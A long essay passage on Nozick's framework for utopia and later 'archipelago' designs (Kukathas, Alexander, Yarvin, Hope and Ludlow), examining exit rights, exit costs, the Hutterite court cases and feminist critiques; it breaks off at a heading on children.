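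This idea of common ground is the most promising of three arguments for the minimal state that Bader finds in the chapter. Another is that the minimal state is inspiring. Bader replies that communities may inspire their members, but the framework around them will inspire only people who already like the idea of everyone pursuing their own ideal. Many larger states also leave room for communes and monasteries, so this argument doesn't favour the minimal state over them. The third argument is that the framework is the best means of approaching utopia, which Bader thinks could justify things Nozick would never accept. For example, a commune might fail unless its only carpenter stays, when he would rather live in the town. Forcing him to stay would give forty people the life they want but deny it to one. If the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible, that looks like an improvement. Nozick's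 side constraints forbid it, but they can't be derived from an argument about the best means to an end.

The common-ground argument avoids weighing people against each other because it rests on what is compatible with everyone living in their own ideal community. Suppose a state makes all shops close on Sundays. If a shopkeeper's ideal town has a Sunday market, the law makes his utopia impossible. If nobody wants to trade on a Sunday, the law changes nothing. Bader generalises this to every restriction beyond the minimal state, arguing that it either keeps somebody from their ideal community or has no effect. So in a world where everyone lived in their own utopia, any state would in practice do only what a minimal state does.

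This seems right about utopia itself, but it explains little about how to reach it. A fund to help people move would be unnecessary in utopia, where nobody wants to move. But Bader accepts that the same fund might bring utopia closer in a world where thousands of people can't afford to leave communities they dislike.

### Is the framework neutral?

The common-ground argument also seems to leave out the imperialists. In *Stability and Utopia; A Critique of Nozick’s Framework Argument*, Fowler judged that the good parts of Nozick's theory were not new and the new parts were not good. Part of his case, which Bader quotes, is that the minimal state forces its own ideals on the communities inside it. The philosophers S. A. Hailwood and Eric Mack similarly thought that Nozick could exclude imperialists only by tacitly relying on the moral claims about rights that this part of his book was supposed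 to do without. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016) argues that Nozick's proposal was appealing because it took no side about which world is best, and that it loses some of this appeal once it has to rule against imperialists.

Bader replies that the framework excludes imperialist behaviour but not imperialist communities. People who think that everyone should live in a commune can still have a commune and run it as they like, and they would not prefer to belong to any other community. The framework frustrates only their wishes about how others live or about the framework itself.

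He then gives a reason for setting those wishes aside. If the communard wants everyone to live in communes and the abbot wants everyone to live in monasteries, no possible world satisfies both. But a world can contain a commune for her and a monastery for him. In Bader's terms, preferences about one's own community can in principle all be satisfied together, while preferences about other people's communities can't. Utopia is supposed to be the best world for each of us, so it can only take account of preferences that can all be satisfied together. He concedes to Fowler that the framework is imposed on people who would prefer a different one, but the same would be true of any other framework. Unlike the others, this one is compatible with whatever anyone wants for their own community.

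This reply faces two difficulties. The communard and her friends may need fifty people for a commune when only forty in the whole world want one. Bader's own example of a community that can't survive without one unwilling member raises the same kind of conflict, and in both cases the preferences are only about the person's own community. Bader could answer that adding more communards to the world would satisfy her without taking anything away from the abbot, whereas adding people would never help if each of them wanted everyone to live their way. This distinguishes the two kinds of preference, but people can add companions at will only in Nozick's model, so the framework will still leave some modest, unaggressive wishes unmet in the actual world.

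The other difficulty is the phrase "for each of us", which Bader takes to be part of what "utopia" means. An imperialist who thinks that most people's ideals are worthless has no reason to accept a definition on which those ideals count as much as his own. The critics expected to find a premise of equality in a theory of rights, but it seems to be in the definition instead. The argument therefore has a moral premise, though this isn't a serious problem for readers who already believe that everyone counts equally, who probably include most of the people Nozick wanted to persuade.

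The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against imperialists that coercion cuts short people's search for what suits them. One objection is that we would learn even more from a contest with no rules, which would show which communities can defend themselves. The encyclopedia answers that the framework is itself such an experiment, in which peaceful communities learn how to cooperate against aggressive ones. That explains why peaceful communities would build a framework, but an imperialist who expects to win has no reason to help them.

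### Property, killing and brainwashing

Even if Bader's version of the argument succeeds, it doesn't lead to the minimal state of Parts I and II. It sets an upper limit on what the state may do but no lower limit. It leaves open whether we would do better with no state at all, or with what Nozick called an ultraminimal state, which protects only people who pay for protection. The argument also doesn't include a theory of property. Nozick wants a central authority to stop communities from seizing each other's assets, but as Bader points out, we first have to know whose assets they are.

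Bader's worst cases arise because the test for utopia depends only on who exists at a given time and what they want then. Suppose twelve monks live in a monastery and two of them would rather be somewhere else. The monastery fails the test. If the abbot poisons those two, the ten who remain are all content, and it passes. He could get the same result by brainwashing the two until they preferred his monastery to any other community. Or he could kidnap people who turned out to like it there. People would no doubt prefer a world without brainwashing, Bader notes, but that isn't a preference about which community to belong to, so it doesn't affect the result.

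The model had restrictions against creating people who wanted to be slaves, but the framework has no such restrictions. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions suggests adding a clause that people's judgments about their community must be authentic. It gives the example of someone who wants to dance only because their mother, who once hoped to be a dancer, scolded every other ambition out of them. But, as the blog says, nobody agrees on how to tell an authentic preference from a manipulated one, and upbringing shapes all of us.

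We could instead say that a community counts as a utopia only if it came about without killing, kidnapping or brainwashing. This is close to how Nozick treats property in Part II, where present holdings are just if people acquired them justly. But to decide which histories are acceptable, we would have to go back to the theory of rights to know what people may do to each other.

### Contracts to stay

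The two halves of the book lead to opposite conclusions in one case. Suppose a commune pays for a member to train as a doctor, and in return she agrees to work there for ten years. After four years, she wants to move to the market town.

Enforcing contracts is one of the minimal state's few jobs, so by the standards of Parts I and II, the commune may hold her to the agreement. Nozick doesn't count this as coercion, since she consented and nobody is violating her rights. But the standard in Part III is whether people want to be where they are. The doctor no longer does, and if only force keeps her in the commune, it isn't a utopia for her. Bader concludes that Parts I and II forbid her to break the contract, whereas Part III allows her to leave, and even requires it if the world is to be a meta-utopia.

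Nozick saw that cases like this would be complicated and didn't settle them. But he believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, and that people could use the framework to contract out of the framework itself. If everyone contracted out, he said, the framework wouldn't operate again until the next generation came of age.

A natural compromise is to let the doctor go and make her repay the cost of her training. Bader's reading is compatible with this, because it objects only to exit costs that keep people in communities they would otherwise leave. A debt she could pay off from her earnings in the town might be acceptable, but one she could never pay would effectively prevent her from leaving. But if communes can't hold doctors to any agreement, they may stop training them, and people who want to live in a commune with its own doctor will lose that option. A very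 strong right to leave can therefore reduce the range of communities available.

### Nozick's later doubts

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate". According to the writer Julian Sanchez, an essay in that book, "The Zig-Zag of Politics", created the popular impression that Nozick had given up libertarianism altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his change of mind, real or apparent, to his idea of symbolic utility, the value an action has because of what it stands for, apart from its effects. For example, citizens may want to help the poor together, through their government, partly to express their whole society's concern for the poor.

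A commune can look after its own poor, and its members can send money to the poor elsewhere, but they can't act in the name of everyone. Someone who wants the whole society to act together therefore has a preference about the framework itself, which is one of the kinds of preference that Bader's argument sets aside. Such a person need not be an imperialist in any ordinary sense, and may be happy to let the monks live as they please as long as they pay their share.

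Nozick's retreat was only partial. In 1997, he said the 1989 book expressed reservations about "some of the views" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and in a 2001 interview with Sanchez he said the rumours of his apostasy were "much exaggerated". His last book, *Invariances* (2001), divides ethics into layers and holds that a society may enforce only one of them, respect for people's negative rights. This would again rule out compulsory aid to the poor. But it relies on a moral claim about what people may force on each other, and his chapter on utopia was meant to do without premises of that kind.

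## Three archipelago designs compared

Kukathas (2003), in *The Liberal Archipelago*, starts from the premise that nobody should have to live in a way they can't in good conscience accept, which is the sort of moral premise Nozick tried to avoid in his chapter. On this view, people must be free to live with those who share their convictions and to leave those who don't, so Kukathas makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. The result closely resembles Nozick's framework, but Kukathas doesn't discuss Nozick's chapter, an omission that *The Inviolable Conscience* (Mises Review, 2005) describes as somewhat surprising.

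Scott Alexander's Archipelago and Curtis Yarvin's Patchwork also consist of many communities that people may leave. The three designs differ mainly in how they protect the freedom to leave. Kukathas relies on a thin framework of law, Alexander on a world government, and Yarvin on the profit motive.

### Groups under no common ruler

Kukathas's archipelago consists of groups and associations of every kind. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, quote his description of a "society of societies" that no single authority created or controls. The groups' jurisdictions can overlap, so a monk might answer to his order in some matters and to the village council in others. People can found a group by associating, without anyone's approval. The members set the rules, enforce them on whoever stays, and exclude whoever won't comply. Policy's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*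 (2003) explains that the liberal society is the sea in the archipelago metaphor, and the islands in it needn't be liberal. In Big Think's *Plato and Hobbes*, Kukathas says he also had the opposite in mind, the "gulag archipelago" of Soviet labour camps, whose prisoners were not free to leave.

Most political theorists ask what a government should do, but Kukathas asks who should have authority, as Fagan points out in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*. Kukathas answers that nobody should have authority over everyone's way of life. He thinks political authority should uphold a framework of law in which groups can live together peacefully, and be indifferent to whether their members flourish.

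Kukathas disagrees with the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, who would help minorities preserve their cultures but wouldn't let them deny girls an education. Kymlicka values autonomy, the freedom to assess one's aims and change them. Kukathas would give minorities no special help or supervision, because he thinks an unexamined life can be worth living.

Kukathas's example is a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his locality and is in no position to evaluate his beliefs. But he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that he may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his worldview. That seems a good reply to anyone who wants the state to make people examine their lives. The argument is less helpful to the fisherman's daughter, who may be unhappy with the life her parents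 expect of her and has never heard of any other.

Kukathas accepts this consequence. He counts a contented village wife, whom he calls Fatima, as free even if she doesn't know that she could leave. Susan Moller Okin and Brian Barry attacked this view. He also holds that people are free to leave however much they would lose by going. "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom", he writes in a passage that Mises Review quotes. His order gives children no separate protection. In 2002, he admitted that it could contain female genital mutilation and ritual scarring, and that it left children "at the mercy of their groups". He would still rather accept this than give states the authority to decide what is right when their citizens disagree about it.

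It isn't clear that conscience can justify all this. Suppose an abbot believes that a doubting monk will be damned if he leaves. Kukathas would forbid him to lock the gate but let him run a school that teaches boys nothing they could use elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat ask why the abbot's conscience entitles him to obstruct people by limiting their education but not by locking them in, and why it doesn't also entitle him to stop sin in other communities. Kukathas can answer that nobody's conscience would be safe without a rule against force. But this is an argument for protecting everyone's conscience fairly, which Baccarini and Perhat think also requires giving people the knowledge and skills to leave.

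They make a similar point about Odysseus, whom Kukathas uses to show that conscience and autonomy can conflict. Odysseus had himself tied up so that he could hear the Sirens and still get home. But he also chose for his crew by covering their ears, though some of them may have thought the song worth dying for. Parents who keep their children from learning about other ways of life similarly choose for them.

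Kukathas (2009), in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, describes two designs and says there is no third way. In a Federation of Liberty, communities run themselves by their own standards, while in a Union of Liberty, one authority upholds liberty everywhere. He concedes that a Federation might contain no community that values liberty and might even allow slavery by law, although in 1992 he had backed the right to exit with a ban on slavery. A Union might turn into a strong authority with little respect for dissenting traditions. He finds the Federation "arguably preferable".

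### A government that keeps the doors open

Alexander's design, from his 2014 blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged), looks like an attempt at a third way. He starts from a problem with the principle that people may do whatever doesn't harm others. A cigarette billboard involves no violence or theft, but more people get cancer because of it. If the government may act only against violence and theft, it has to leave the billboard alone. But if it may also act against indirect harms, everyone who dislikes their neighbours' habits will claim that those habits cause one, and people will go back to fighting over how everyone should live. Alexander's solution is for people who agree about such things to live together.

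In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group of like-minded friends large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. The founders usually write a charter that sets out their ideals and form of government, which can be anything from absolute monarchy to direct democracy. Colonies may turn newcomers away, except for the capital, which has to admit everyone.

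The capital belongs to the central authority, UniGov, which has these powers:

- It runs a single military, to which every community contributes, and uses it to stop any community from invading another.
- It stops communities from harming outsiders, for example through carbon emissions, and can use the military for this too.
- It protects communities from unwanted contact. Each decides how much outside media to let in, and nobody may force more on it.
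- It guarantees exit. Anyone can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another community. If a community holds people back or threatens their families, UniGov burns the city and salts the fields.
- It enforces strict laws on raising children. Every child must also take a class with a UniGov representative, who describes the other communities and explains how to leave.
- It collects taxes. People who benefit from a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them may owe extra.

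Alexander says that UniGov does "very very little" and compares it to the minimal state. The comparison is hard to accept, because Nozick's state doesn't make anyone pay for other people's schooling, whereas UniGov sends a teacher to every child in the world. Even a community that rejects modern technology has to let the teacher in. Alexander later imagines taxing richer communities to help poorer ones as well. By Kukathas's standards, UniGov is some way towards a Union, although it leaves adults free to live under nearly any rules they like.

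An apparent early draft of the post, which survives on a text-comparison website, suggests why Alexander wanted a strong centre. He traces the idea to an online game of invented countries, where nobody could explain why the players with mile-long starships hadn't conquered the players who still jousted on horseback. So in 2011 he started another game, in which a world government with superhuman powers confined each country to the level of technology its founders had chosen. About two dozen people agreed to take part, and their countries included liberal democracies, tribes of cannibals and a copy of Plato's Republic in a cave. Real communities would face the same problem, because if they differ as much as the designers hope, they will probably also differ in military strength, and Kukathas's islands have only mutual toleration to protect them.

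But someone has to run a strong central government. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, an anonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, asks who controls the military, who teaches and who sets the curriculum. Alexander imagines people happily paying taxes to UniGov but gives them no say in it, which the essay calls taxation without representation.

This seems the most damaging of the essay's objections, because the obvious remedy is only partial. If the archipelago elects its government and communards are 2 percent of the voters, the other 98 percent decide what the communards' children learn about private property. A constitution could restrict the class to a list of places and directions for reaching them, but somebody would still have to make UniGov obey it.

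The essay also predicts that communities would split at every quarrel until most had only one or two members. Alexander can reply that most people want neighbours, and that ships go only to groups that can support themselves. The essay then makes the opposite objection, that people will put up with oppression in a large community because it produces things they need. Which happens more often would depend on how well a small community could live.

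Its remaining complaint is that we can learn nothing about our world from one with a wizard in it. Readers replied that we can use the post's model to judge real decisions, such as whether to let California secede, by whether they bring us closer to the archipelago. Alexander's own view is similar. He concedes that we have no vast unsettled frontier and that the design doesn't look practical, but he wants more of it "on the margin". For instance, he would let a conservative Christian law school in Canada keep its rules on sex, and he hopes that people will increasingly live by the norms of online subcultures. Meaningness' unfinished web page *archipelago politics* agrees that Archipelago is the natural political form of subcultures, but holds that neither can work. An online subculture can give people friends and moderators, but it can't get a child out of a violent home, and doing that was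 one of the main reasons for having UniGov.

### Cities run for profit

Yarvin wrote about Patchwork under the name Mencius Moldbug. Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader* places his "Patchwork: A Positive Vision" next to Alexander's post, but the two designs treat central power in opposite ways. In Patchwork, each unit is a small sovereign state owned by a company, which acquires the territory, sets the rules and decides whom to admit. Residents are its customers and have no vote. There is no higher authority, so nobody outside the unit checks what children learn, and a resident with a complaint can only take it to the company or leave.

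Profit is supposed to take the place of both votes and UniGov. For example, a city with 100,000 residents might make a profit of $10,000 a year from each, or $1 billion in total. If the company charges everyone $2,000 more and a fifth of them leave, its profit falls to 80,000 × $12,000 = $960 million. The $40 million loss gives it a reason not to overcharge people who can leave.

If the company raised its charges and locked the gate, it might do better in the first year, making 100,000 × $12,000 = $1.2 billion. But nobody moves willingly to a city they can't leave, so no newcomers would replace the residents who die. If the city lost 2 percent of its residents a year, then after ten years the company would be making less than with the gate open, and the gap would keep widening.

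So the decision depends on how much the shareholders care about later profits. Let r be the yearly return they could get on their money elsewhere. In billions of dollars, the open city is worth 1/r to them and the locked city is worth 1.2/(r + 0.02). At a return of 5 percent, the open city is worth $20 billion and the locked one about $17 billion, so they leave the gate open. At 15 percent, the open city is worth about $6.7 billion and the locked one about $7.1 billion. With these figures, locking the gate pays whenever r is above 10 percent.

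This calculation applies only if the city has to attract its residents. If enough children are born there to replace the people who die, the population doesn't fall, and the locked city is worth more at any rate of return. Patchwork therefore gives the least protection to people who never chose their city.

Even a company that plans for the long term has reason to protect only the residents whose departure would hurt its profits, and only as a group. It could stop one engineer who knows the weak points of its defences from leaving without deterring many newcomers. A sick man who costs the company more than he pays would be free to leave, but no other company would profit from admitting him. The companies might also agree to return each other's runaways, and no higher court would exist to forbid it.

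### Rights that nobody can sign away

Hope and Ludlow (2025), in *Farewell to Westphalia*, reject central authority as firmly as Yarvin does, but give every community duties to its members. Their "blockchain communities" keep their records and rules on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers with no single one in control. A community doesn't need land, so next-door neighbours can live under different governments and one person can belong to several. Refugees could found one without waiting for a state to take them in. Communities may refuse applicants, though Hope and Ludlow suggest that only cultural communities should be exclusive and that economic ones should be open to all.

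Hope and Ludlow take what people lose by leaving more seriously than Kukathas does. A woman who has paid into her community's pension scheme all her life and holds her savings in its own currency may be free to leave, but if the currency is worthless elsewhere, leaving will ruin her. Hope and Ludlow want people to be able to take what they have acquired with them, but admit that some of it can never be moved.

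The authors' most distinctive claim is that members can't give up the right to leave, even voluntarily. A Puritan town may renounce music, but its members must be able to find out what they are missing, because people who don't know the alternatives can't make much use of the right to leave. A voluntary slave would have to keep access to basic education and knowledge of other communities, along with a deposit large enough to start again elsewhere. The authors accept that this rules out pure voluntary slavery, which Nozick would have allowed. The doctor who promised her commune ten years could leave after four, though the authors are less definite about what she would owe the commune.

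A community may still tell its members that the outside world is depraved, as long as they can check for themselves. Hope and Ludlow don't expect this to destroy traditional communities, and cite the Mennonites, Quakers, Mormons and Hasidic Jews, who have lasted while living among people with very different morals. These examples show that a community can survive such contact, but not how many others failed to. If some dissolve, Hope and Ludlow accept the loss, writing that "the right to exit trumps community integrity."

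They have no separate scheme for children, although they recognise that people born into a community never agreed to its terms. There is also no permanent body to enforce any of these rights. If a community stops its members from leaving, others form a temporary alliance and cut it off from their networks. This could hurt a community that depends on online trade, but it might also cut its members off from the outside information they are entitled to. The book's declaration of rights forbids anyone to obstruct communication between communities and their members.

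### Local freedom and central power

The philosopher Michael Otsuka proposed an archipelago with similar duties in 2003. Even a theocracy would have to educate its young people well enough that they could make informed choices and leave without endangering their well-being. Baccarini and Perhat prefer this to Kukathas's version but doubt that it would last. Leaders who saw that education was emptying their communities would stop providing it, many of them out of sincere conviction. Some central power would have to make them continue, and the archipelago would then be hard to distinguish from an ordinary liberal state that tolerates much variety.

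The same objection applies to Hope and Ludlow, who promise members about as much as Alexander does but have no UniGov to deliver it. Kukathas avoids the problem by promising much less. Yarvin's design has no central power, but it protects the freedom of the company that runs the city.

| | Kukathas's liberal archipelago | Alexander's Archipelago | Yarvin's Patchwork | Hope and Ludlow's blockchain communities |
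|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Groups and associations, which may overlap | Communities with their own territory | Small states that belong to companies | Networks of members, with or without land |
| Founding | People associate | A large enough group gets a ship | A company acquires territory | People adopt common rules and record them |
| Entry | The group decides | The community decides; the capital admits everyone | The company decides | Cultural communities may refuse people; economic ones should be open |
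| Exit | Nobody may stop a member by force | UniGov pays for the journey and punishes obstruction | The company allows it while that is profitable | Members can't sign it away and must keep the means to leave |
| Children | Parents and the group decide | UniGov limits what parents may do and teaches about alternatives | Nobody outside the company checks | No separate scheme, but all members may look outside |
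| Above the units | A framework of law with no single ruler | A government with an army and taxes | Nothing | Temporary alliances |
| Local freedom | Very wide, even over children | Wide over adults, much narrower over children | Very wide for the company; residents have no vote | Wide, except over exit and information |
| Central power | Very little | A great deal | None | None that is permanent |

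## What makes a right to leave effective

Fatima, the contented village wife in Kukathas's book, is an easy case for a bare right to leave, because she never wants to use it. Baccarini and Perhat imagine Meliha, who lives in a similar village and finds its treatment of women outrageous. She decides what to cook for dinner and when to clean the house, but everything else is up to her husband or set by tradition. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she stays because she has never heard of a place where women live differently.

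Meliha's exit right is formal, since nobody would hold her back by force. It isn't effective, because she can't in fact leave.

### What leaving takes

Telling Meliha about other places would remove only one of her obstacles. In the next version of the example, she knows of communities she would prefer, but the journey would probably kill her, and if she survived, she would lack the skills to live there. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that people can really leave only if at least one alternative offers them a decent life, which includes physical safety, health, company and some use for their talents.

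Baccarini and Perhat use an argument from the British political philosopher Brian Barry to answer the objection that cultures disagree about what a decent life is. Barry observed that people everywhere have punished their enemies in much the same ways, with pain, hunger, confinement and mutilation. He also discussed critics who regretted that the end of smallpox in India had left Sittala Devi, the goddess who protected people from it, without a purpose. But her worshippers had valued her because they wanted to be healthy. This seems enough to establish a minimum, though it doesn't determine whether a former monk needs a bed for a month or three years of training.

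People also have to be able to judge the alternatives they hear about. Baccarini and Perhat describe a judge who convicts someone in good faith after an intelligence agency has hidden part of the evidence from her. They say she acts on the agency's conscience, not her own. An abbot who lies to his monks by saying that townspeople rob strangers manipulates them in the same way. If he believes it, he isn't manipulating them, but they are no better informed. They need some way to check what he tells them.

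Someone also has to let the leaver in. In *Thinking About Groups*, a discussion of a book by the political theorist Jacob Levy, Holbo (2017) describes a town where all the white families agree not to hire, sell to or share a room with one black family. They also shun any white person who breaks the agreement. Each uses only the ordinary freedom to avoid someone, but together they leave the family with almost no options. Communities in an archipelago could do the same to former monks if each refused to admit them. Of the designs in the previous section, only Alexander's requires one place, the capital, to take everyone.

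Finally, a woman may have information, money and a place to go, but still stay because her brothers have threatened to hurt her sister if she leaves. Any of the designs could forbid the assault. But she has to believe that somebody would prevent it, and a promise to punish her brothers afterwards may not be enough.

Kukathas could reply that this demands too much, because every choice means giving something up. If an employer raises my wages to keep me, I give up more by leaving, but it would be absurd to say the employer has wronged me. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's situation is different because all her prospects outside her community are miserable, and the community's own practices made them so.

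### How much worse a community can make its members' lives

A simple rule shows why the size of exit costs matters. Let h be a member's wellbeing in her present community, a her wellbeing in the best alternative that would admit her, and c her exit cost, all in the same units. She leaves if what she would gain is greater than what it would cost:

a − h > c

Suppose a commune has 100 members, each with a wellbeing of 20. The best alternative also offers 20, but the move itself takes away 6. The leaders start keeping more of the harvest for themselves, and the other members' wellbeing falls to 14. None of them leave, because the gain from moving (20 − 14 = 6) is no greater than the loss. If their wellbeing fell to 13, all of them would leave. The leaders can therefore reduce the other members' wellbeing by as much as the move would take away, without losing anyone.

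In practice, how much members will put up with depends on what they believe about the alternatives. If the leaders convince them that life elsewhere is worth only 15, they will put up with 15 − 6 = 9. Uncertain admission has the same effect. If the alternative worth 20 admits half of those who apply and the rest end up with 10, leaving is worth 15 on average, and members who go by the average will again put up with 9.

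The rule also clarifies the employer's case. A pay rise increases h, while confiscating a leaver's savings increases c. Either can stop someone from leaving, but the pay rise makes her better off, whereas the threat of confiscation gives her nothing and lets the community treat her worse later. Kukathas is right that making it costly to leave isn't always wrong, but his example covers only costs that come from making it better to stay.

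Exit costs also differ from person to person. Suppose that 60 members of the commune are young and can leave at a cost of 2, while 40 are old and can leave only at a cost of 10. Suppose also that the leaders must take the same amount from everyone. If they take 2 from each person, everybody stays and the leaders get 200. If they take 10, the young leave, but the leaders get 400 from the old. The young people's freedom to leave protects the old only if the leaders need the young, as they might if nobody else could bring in the harvest.

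### Leaving and complaining

Members who dislike how their community is run can also try to change it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and asked how each affects the other. He had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. He argued that the customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and that the railways could survive without their money because the state supported them.

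The same thing can happen in a commune. Suppose 55 of its 100 members want to elect the treasurer and 45 don't. If they all stay, the reform passes. If the ten keenest reformers lose patience and leave before the vote, the result is 45 to 45 and nothing changes. A smaller share of members is now discontented, so the commune looks healthier, but 45 people still live under a rule they wanted to abolish. Leaders who understand this may be happy to pay the reformers' travel costs. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had often encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

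The possibility of leaving strengthens complaints, because leaders have more reason to listen to someone they might lose. Hirschman thought loyalty helps by keeping people in a group long enough to try to change it. In a 1993 article on East Germany, he reconsidered the relationship between leaving and complaining. For decades, the departure of discontented people had weakened the opposition there. But in 1989, the flight of thousands through Hungary helped set off mass protests by people who stayed. Whether departures strengthen or weaken protest probably depends on whether they are sudden and visible, and whether enough critics remain.

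### Which costs a state may reduce

Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) divides exit costs into intrinsic, associative and external ones. Intrinsic costs are part of no longer belonging to the group. An excommunicated Catholic, for example, loses the sacraments, and no government can replace them. Associative costs arise when other people use their own freedom, as when former friends stop visiting. A state could try to prevent this, but a liberal state shouldn't, because it would have to force people to keep company with someone they wish to avoid. External costs are those a group has no right to impose, such as getting someone sacked for changing religion. The state may prevent these or compensate people for them.

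A Canadian case shows how heavy associative costs can be. Randy Wall, an estate agent in Calgary, lost many clients when his congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses expelled him, because the other Witnesses would no longer deal with him. The Catholic Register's *Supreme court ruling a boost for religious freedom* (2018) reported that the Supreme Court of Canada decided unanimously in May 2018 that courts have no authority over a religious group's rules. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC says courts can't decide procedural fairness of religious organizations* quotes the reasoning that judicial review concerns state decisions, and a congregation isn't the state. In Barry's terms, the lost business was probably an associative cost, since nobody has a duty to buy a house through a particular agent. If Wall had worked for a Witness who sacked him for leaving the faith, the cost would have been external, although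 he might have lost the same income.

Holbo's town is difficult for Barry's scheme because all the costs there are associative, and together they are crushing. Holbo suggests something like an antitrust law, under which the more power a group had, the more closely it would have to respect liberal standards. Twelve monks could shun whomever they liked, but the state could act if a whole town shunned someone. Holbo admits that this is much less clear than a rule that anyone may refuse to associate with anyone. Someone would also have to decide when a group has become too powerful.

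### The Hutterites who asked for their share

*Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) concerned Hutterites, Christians who farm together and own nothing individually. Esau describes in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* how some members of a Manitoba colony adopted the faith of the Radio Church of God. The colony expelled them, and they claimed a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsion and denied them any share of the assets.

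Justice Ritchie, for the majority, called the colony "merely an arm of the church". Although the colony was a prosperous farm, he held that it was not a business partnership and that no member was entitled to a share of its profits. *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a Canadian Court of Appeal tax case about colonies in Alberta, shows what such an arrangement involves. Members gave their colony everything they owned and anything they inherited later. They worked without pay and received food, clothes, housing, medical care and schooling for their children. Anyone who left or was expelled took nothing, not even what they had brought. Tax officials had assessed each member on a share of the farm's profits, but the court followed *Hofer* and held that a member's income was only the value of his keep.

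Most Hutterites live and work in a colony from birth to death, as Esau notes, so someone who leaves has only the skills that colony life provided. In Barry's terms, losing a place in the church is an intrinsic cost, and losing the company of old friends is an associative one. Losing the value of thirty years' work seems to be an external cost, because a court could order the colony to pay something without telling the church whom to accept as a member.

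The colony has a serious answer, which is that holding property in common is part of its religion. Suppose it has 100 members and land worth $10 million. If everyone who left could take $100,000, the colony would have to raise the money each time, perhaps by selling land. Each member would in effect own a private share, which would change the religious practice considerably. People who joined as adults also agreed to the terms.

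Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, and that a church can't make rules that take this freedom away from its members. He considered it almost impossible for people in a colony to reject its teaching when they would lose so much. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that people who leave should receive a full share. A smaller sum, enough to live on while learning a trade, would make leaving much easier without breaking up the farm.

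When the Hutterite church in Manitoba split in the 1990s, according to Esau, the leaders of the two sides ended a series of lawsuits by agreeing to divide the assets of the disputed colonies in proportion to each side's numbers. Colonies can therefore divide property when large groups part, but they might not be able to afford to pay people who leave one at a time, and a single dissenter has much less power to negotiate.

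The colony in *Hofer* expelled the members after they changed their religion. When a group can expel people, a high exit cost also makes dissent dangerous, so it can suppress complaints as well as departures. The courts gave some protection against this at Lakeside, another Manitoba colony, where the Supreme Court cancelled several expulsions in 1992 because the members hadn't received proper notice. But the colony then gave notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the expulsions and confirmed that the members had no share in the colony's assets, although they had spent their whole lives there. They later joined one side of the split and could have claimed the assets, but their religion forbade them to bring lawsuits, so a right that they had to go to court to use would have been of little help to them.

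### Girls and women

Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues that girls and women often have the most reason to leave a group and the least ability to do so. In many patriarchal communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers and marry young, sometimes without choosing their husbands. They also learn from an early age that their role is to look after a family. By adulthood, such a girl may have children and no income, and may not see where she lives as her decision to make. The practices that give her a reason to leave also make leaving harder. Because nobody expects her to leave, she also has less influence at home.

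Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, makes a similar criticism of the theorists Bhikhu Parekh, Will Kymlicka and Kukathas. They disagree about the value of culture, but all three rely on a right of exit to protect people from oppressive groups, though only Kukathas unequivocally considers it sufficient. Fagan says such theories usually assume people are about equally able to leave. But leaving may require a woman to reject the values she learned to judge by, and Fagan concludes that for some women the option to leave doesn't effectively exist. Some women do leave such communities, but we can infer little from them about how hard leaving would be for the others.

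Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013). His theory already had an answer to Okin, because his right to exit only forbids forcing people to stay and isn't meant to guarantee that they can leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he also argues that respecting freedom of conscience includes respecting people who don't value it. He thinks dissenters and the majority should separate if they can't agree, though he accepts that no fundamental right settles the terms of separation.

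A practical worry also supports his position. To guarantee every girl an effective exit, someone would need the power to see how families bring up their children and to overrule them. States have badly misused that power. Canada and Australia, for example, took many Indigenous children from their families, supposedly for the children's own good.

Baccarini and Perhat argue against Kukathas from his own premise that the freedom to leave is what makes a society free. They argue that, if this is true, a community can't also be entitled to stop its members from acquiring the abilities they need to leave. Without these abilities, members have a freedom like the one Jean-Paul Sartre attributed even to a prisoner, who can still choose how to respond to being in prison. They don't want the state to make anyone live independently, and they accept that Fatima may stay where she is.

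This is a good argument against keeping girls ignorant. It is less clear that it shows anyone has a duty to pay for their journey, because failing to help them leave isn't the same as preventing them from learning how. To establish that duty, Baccarini and Perhat need their further claim that society should protect everyone's conscience fairly. Kukathas may reject that claim if enforcing it requires a state.

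Even an effective right to leave may not be enough. As Holbo explains, critics like Okin object that a girl at 18 may have to give up her family, church and neighbours just to get the equality that other citizens take for granted. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, points out that groups restrict their members in ways that would be obviously unjust if a state did so, and that members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". Nozick's remark about tsarist Russia implies that we don't accept this answer from states. Green asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights. It probably is for members of a chess club, but Meliha has more to fear from leaving her village than many emigrants have from leaving their country. In her case, the argument supports some rights inside the community as well as the right to leave it.

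### Children

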